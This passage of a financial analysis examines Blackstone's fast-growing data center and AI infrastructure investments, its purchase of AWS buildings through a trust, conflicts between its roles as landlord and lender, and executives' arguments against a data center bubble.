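That claim can't be right if it includes the hyperscalers. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than the combined value of all the data centers that Blackstone's funds own or are building. On Blackstone's second-quarter call in July, Schwarzman more defensibly called the firm "one of the largest private capital providers" in AI (Blackstone, 2026).

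Even among investment firms, Blackstone's purchases don't stand out. A letter to Blackstone about private equity firms' ownership of data centers, on the website of the US Senate Banking Committee, mentions a $15 billion purchase of CyrusOne by KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners, and an $11 billion purchase of Switch by DigitalBridge and IFM Investors. Blackstone paid $10.0 billion for QTS in 2021 and $16.1 billion for AirTrunk. The bigger difference is how much its data center business has grown since:

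| Date | Data centers, including those under construction | Possible further development |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, before AirTrunk | $55 billion | more than $70 billion |
| Late 2024, with AirTrunk | $70 billion | more than $100 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $130 billion | |
| April 2026 | more than $150 billion | $160 billion |
| July 2026 | $185 billion | $200 billion |

The late 2024 figures come from Constellation Research's *Blackstone's data center portfolio swells to $70 billion*, and the rest come from Quartz and the two earnings calls. AirTrunk accounts for most of the first increase. Blackstone announced no purchase as large as the $55 billion added in the first half of 2026, so that increase must have come mainly from new construction and higher valuations.

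The $185 billion probably includes borrowed money, as the $5.0 billion for the AWS portfolio does, so it is hard to compare with the $1.35 trillion Blackstone manages, which is mainly money clients have invested or promised to invest. If half of the $185 billion were borrowed, the clients' share would be about $93 billion, or 7% of the $1.35 trillion. The $185 billion also includes some buildings used for ordinary cloud computing rather than AI, and it excludes Blackstone's power companies and the loans it has made.

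Blackstone expects to lease more than three times as much data center capacity in 2026 as in any earlier year. This shows that the business is accelerating but doesn't measure Blackstone's market share.

### What the main holdings do

QTS and AirTrunk find land and power, sign up tenants, and build and run data centers. QTS works in the United States and Europe, and AirTrunk in the Asia-Pacific region. When it was purchased, AirTrunk had 800 megawatts of capacity and enough land to add more than a gigawatt. Its price was about $20 million per megawatt of existing capacity, compared with $7.7 million for the AWS shells, but that price also included the spare land and a company able to build on it.

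Blackstone thinks land with access to power is the scarcest part of AI infrastructure. Gray told investors in July that the firm had sites around the world with permits and electricity for 15 gigawatts of data centers. That is about 23 times the capacity of the AWS portfolio.

In the second quarter of 2026, Blackstone and Google set up a company that will rent out computing on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Blackstone is initially investing up to $5 billion. Schwarzman called the company the first "neocloud" for these chips, a term for newer cloud companies that specialize in AI computing. A neocloud's income is less predictable than that of a landlord with a 12-year lease, because it has to keep finding customers at good prices while its chips lose value.

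Blackstone's lending is larger. In the same quarter, it joined the chip designer Broadcom and another investment firm in a lending program that began with $35 billion for one gigawatt of computing. Schwarzman called this the largest investment in history in private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks. Blackstone did not say how much of the money came from its own clients. The program costs $35 million per megawatt, more than four times as much per megawatt as the AWS buildings, which is consistent with chips and other equipment being most of the cost of AI computing. According to Quartz, Blackstone has also invested in the debt and shares of companies including CoreWeave, a large neocloud.

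Blackstone's energy funds own power companies and the longest cross-country network of gas pipelines in the US. In July its credit business announced a $5.3 billion investment with Williams, an energy infrastructure company, in projects to power data centers.

Blackstone's funds also own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly through products for wealthy individuals. Blackstone and Anthropic have created a company called Ode to help businesses adopt Anthropic's AI.

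These investments would not all suffer from the same piece of bad news:

| Role | Examples | What the investors depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | QTS, AirTrunk | Tenants whose rent covers the cost of building |
| Seller of computing | The venture with Google | Customers for the chips before they go out of date |
| Lender | The Broadcom program | Borrowers who can repay |
| Energy supplier | Utilities and pipelines | Growing demand for power |
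| Shareholder in AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | The companies' growth |
| Owner of finished buildings | The trust | Amazon's rent, then the buildings' value in about 2038 |

### Where the trust fits

A developer makes most of its profit by turning a powered site into a leased building. The trust buys the finished building and collects rent. Blackstone's June 2026 agreement to sell its interest in three Northern Virginia data centers to Digital Realty gives an idea of how large that profit can be.

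The buildings probably belong to a venture that the two companies announced in December 2023. Quartz described it as a $7 billion project for about 500 megawatts, or $14 million per megawatt. At that cost, the three buildings' 288 megawatts would take about $4.0 billion to build. Their gross value in the sale was $7.8 billion, so the total profit would be about $3.8 billion, and a 64% share of it about $2.4 billion. This estimate is rough, since costs may have changed after 2023 and may differ between sites. But it is consistent with Schwarzman's statement to investors in July that Blackstone had sold its stake in a group of data centers at a "multibillion-dollar gain". He didn't name the buyer, but his description fits the Virginia buildings, which were fully leased and still under construction.

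Blackstone was selling data centers in June and buying others in November. Schwarzman cited the sale as evidence of how much the firm's data centers were worth, but didn't explain why it wasn't keeping the ones it sold. The most likely explanation is that the sale and the purchase involved different investors' money. Many of Blackstone's funds have limited lives and have to sell what they own to return money to their clients, while the trust can hold buildings indefinitely.

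The trust could hardly have bought the Virginia stake, because the buildings were unfinished, the $3.5 billion price was far more than its cash, and Blackstone would have been on both sides of the sale. Blackstone was planning to lease a record amount of new data center capacity that year, so the sale does not suggest that it was leaving the business.

Schwarzman told investors that the market for long-term ownership of finished data centers was still "nascent". If it grows, Blackstone's developers will have more potential buyers, which could include the trust. For now, the trust is much too small to be a significant buyer. To buy a tenth of the $185 billion, borrowing 40% of the price, it would need about $11 billion from shareholders, nearly six times what it raised in May. The trust has also added little to Blackstone's income so far, since its base fee of about $4 million a quarter is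 roughly 0.1% of the $3.0 billion in fees that Blackstone earned in the second quarter.

In July, Gray also predicted deals like the one with Amazon. He said that the hyperscalers had an enormous number of data centers on their balance sheets and would probably sell some as they needed more capital. He compared data centers to mobile phone towers, many of which phone companies sold to specialist owners. The comparison makes the AWS deal look slightly better than it is, because a tower owner can rent space to several phone companies and may still have tenants if one leaves, while Amazon is the only tenant in each AWS building.

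### One firm as owner, lender and manager

Blackstone's executives present the firm's many roles as an advantage. Michael Chae, the chief financial officer, said in July that almost all of its businesses could now supply capital to AI companies. Gray argued that owning so many companies gave Blackstone "great insights on the credit side", because it could see how borrowers' industries were doing.

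Blackstone's roles as landlord and lender can create conflicts between its clients. Suppose an AI company rents a data center from QTS and also owes money to a Blackstone credit fund. If the company runs short of cash, QTS's investors will want it to keep paying rent, while the credit fund's investors will want it to repay the loan. Blackstone manages money for both groups. Large investment firms have rules for such cases, but the rules can't ensure that both groups are paid in full if there isn't enough money.

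A more basic problem is that the funds all depend on the same forecast of demand for computing. If Blackstone overestimates that demand, its developers could have empty sites, its borrowers could struggle and its shares in AI companies could fall, all at about the same time. An investor who owns several Blackstone funds may be less diversified than they appear.

The nine AWS buildings in Indiana may be at New Carlisle, a site that Amazon built for computing used by Anthropic. Other Blackstone funds own shares in Anthropic. If the buildings are there, a setback at Anthropic could hurt those funds and also make the buildings less useful to Amazon. The trust would be better protected than the funds, since Amazon would still owe the rent.

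Blackstone's own earnings also depend on AI. Nine of the ten investments whose values it raised most in the second quarter were related to AI, and QTS contributed more than any other holding. Data centers made up 27% of BREIT's portfolio by July, up from 23% in April. Funds like BREIT, which have no end date, pay Blackstone a share of their gains based on estimated values, without waiting for a sale. Across the firm, these payments rose 68% from a year earlier, to $793 million for the quarter. Lower estimates would reduce them even if every tenant kept paying rent.

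The Virginia sale is some evidence that the estimates are right, but weaker evidence than an all-cash sale to an outsider would have been.

### Whether data centers are in a bubble

Schwarzman acknowledged in July the potential for "excessive exuberance" in AI, and said that Blackstone had chosen its investments carefully. In October 2025, a Barclays analyst had asked Gray about a possible data center bubble, and Gray had pointed to long leases with tenants that have investment-grade credit ratings, according to Barchart's *5 revealing analyst questions from Blackstone's Q3 earnings call*.

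In July 2026 another analyst, Devin Ryan of Citizens, asked whether new data centers would still earn as much as the ones Blackstone already owned. High returns usually attract competitors, who build until supply exceeds demand. Gray replied that this cycle was different because chips, power and permits were hard to get, so builders couldn't catch up with demand. He also said data centers don't have a "Miami condo effect", in which rising prices lead developers to build before they have customers. Most data centers are so large and specific to one customer that developers sign the tenant first.

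Gray made a broader version of the argument in Hong Kong on November 3, eight days before the trust signed its contract with Amazon. He said that companies in the telecom boom of the late 1990s built networks and then waited for demand, while AI demand is far ahead of supply. According to 金融界's *黑石总裁兼首席运营官Jon Gray称，黑石所投企业AI模型相关支出过去一年增20倍，算力需求远超供给* (2026), he also said that the counterparties in Blackstone's AI infrastructure contracts are mostly leading hyperscalers, worth $2.5 trillion each on average, which sign for 15 to 20 years.

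The long contracts are the strongest part of this case. A developer with a 15-year lease from a very large company can survive a few bad years, which many telecom companies in 2001 could not. But Amazon's leases with the trust will average only 12 years, below Gray's range. Leases also protect only the landlord, not shareholders in an AI company whose sales disappoint or a neocloud that has to find new customers.

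The comparison with telecom is weaker, because many people in the 1990s also thought demand was growing rapidly. A popular claim then was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Gray's evidence for today's demand includes a twentyfold rise in one year in AI model spending by Blackstone's portfolio companies, according to 观点新媒体's *黑石Jon Gray：AI算力需求远跑在供应前 投资签15至20年长约* (2026). He said the companies were spending more because AI was already producing benefits in areas such as writing code and dealing with customers. That is a better reason to spend than hope alone, but a twentyfold rise from a low base may still be a small sum, and the reports don't give the amounts.

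Blackstone thinks its data center business could double within a few years, and other developers may be planning to expand on the same scale, which could end the shortage Gray describes. QTS and AirTrunk could then build less, but the trust could not, because it would already own its buildings.
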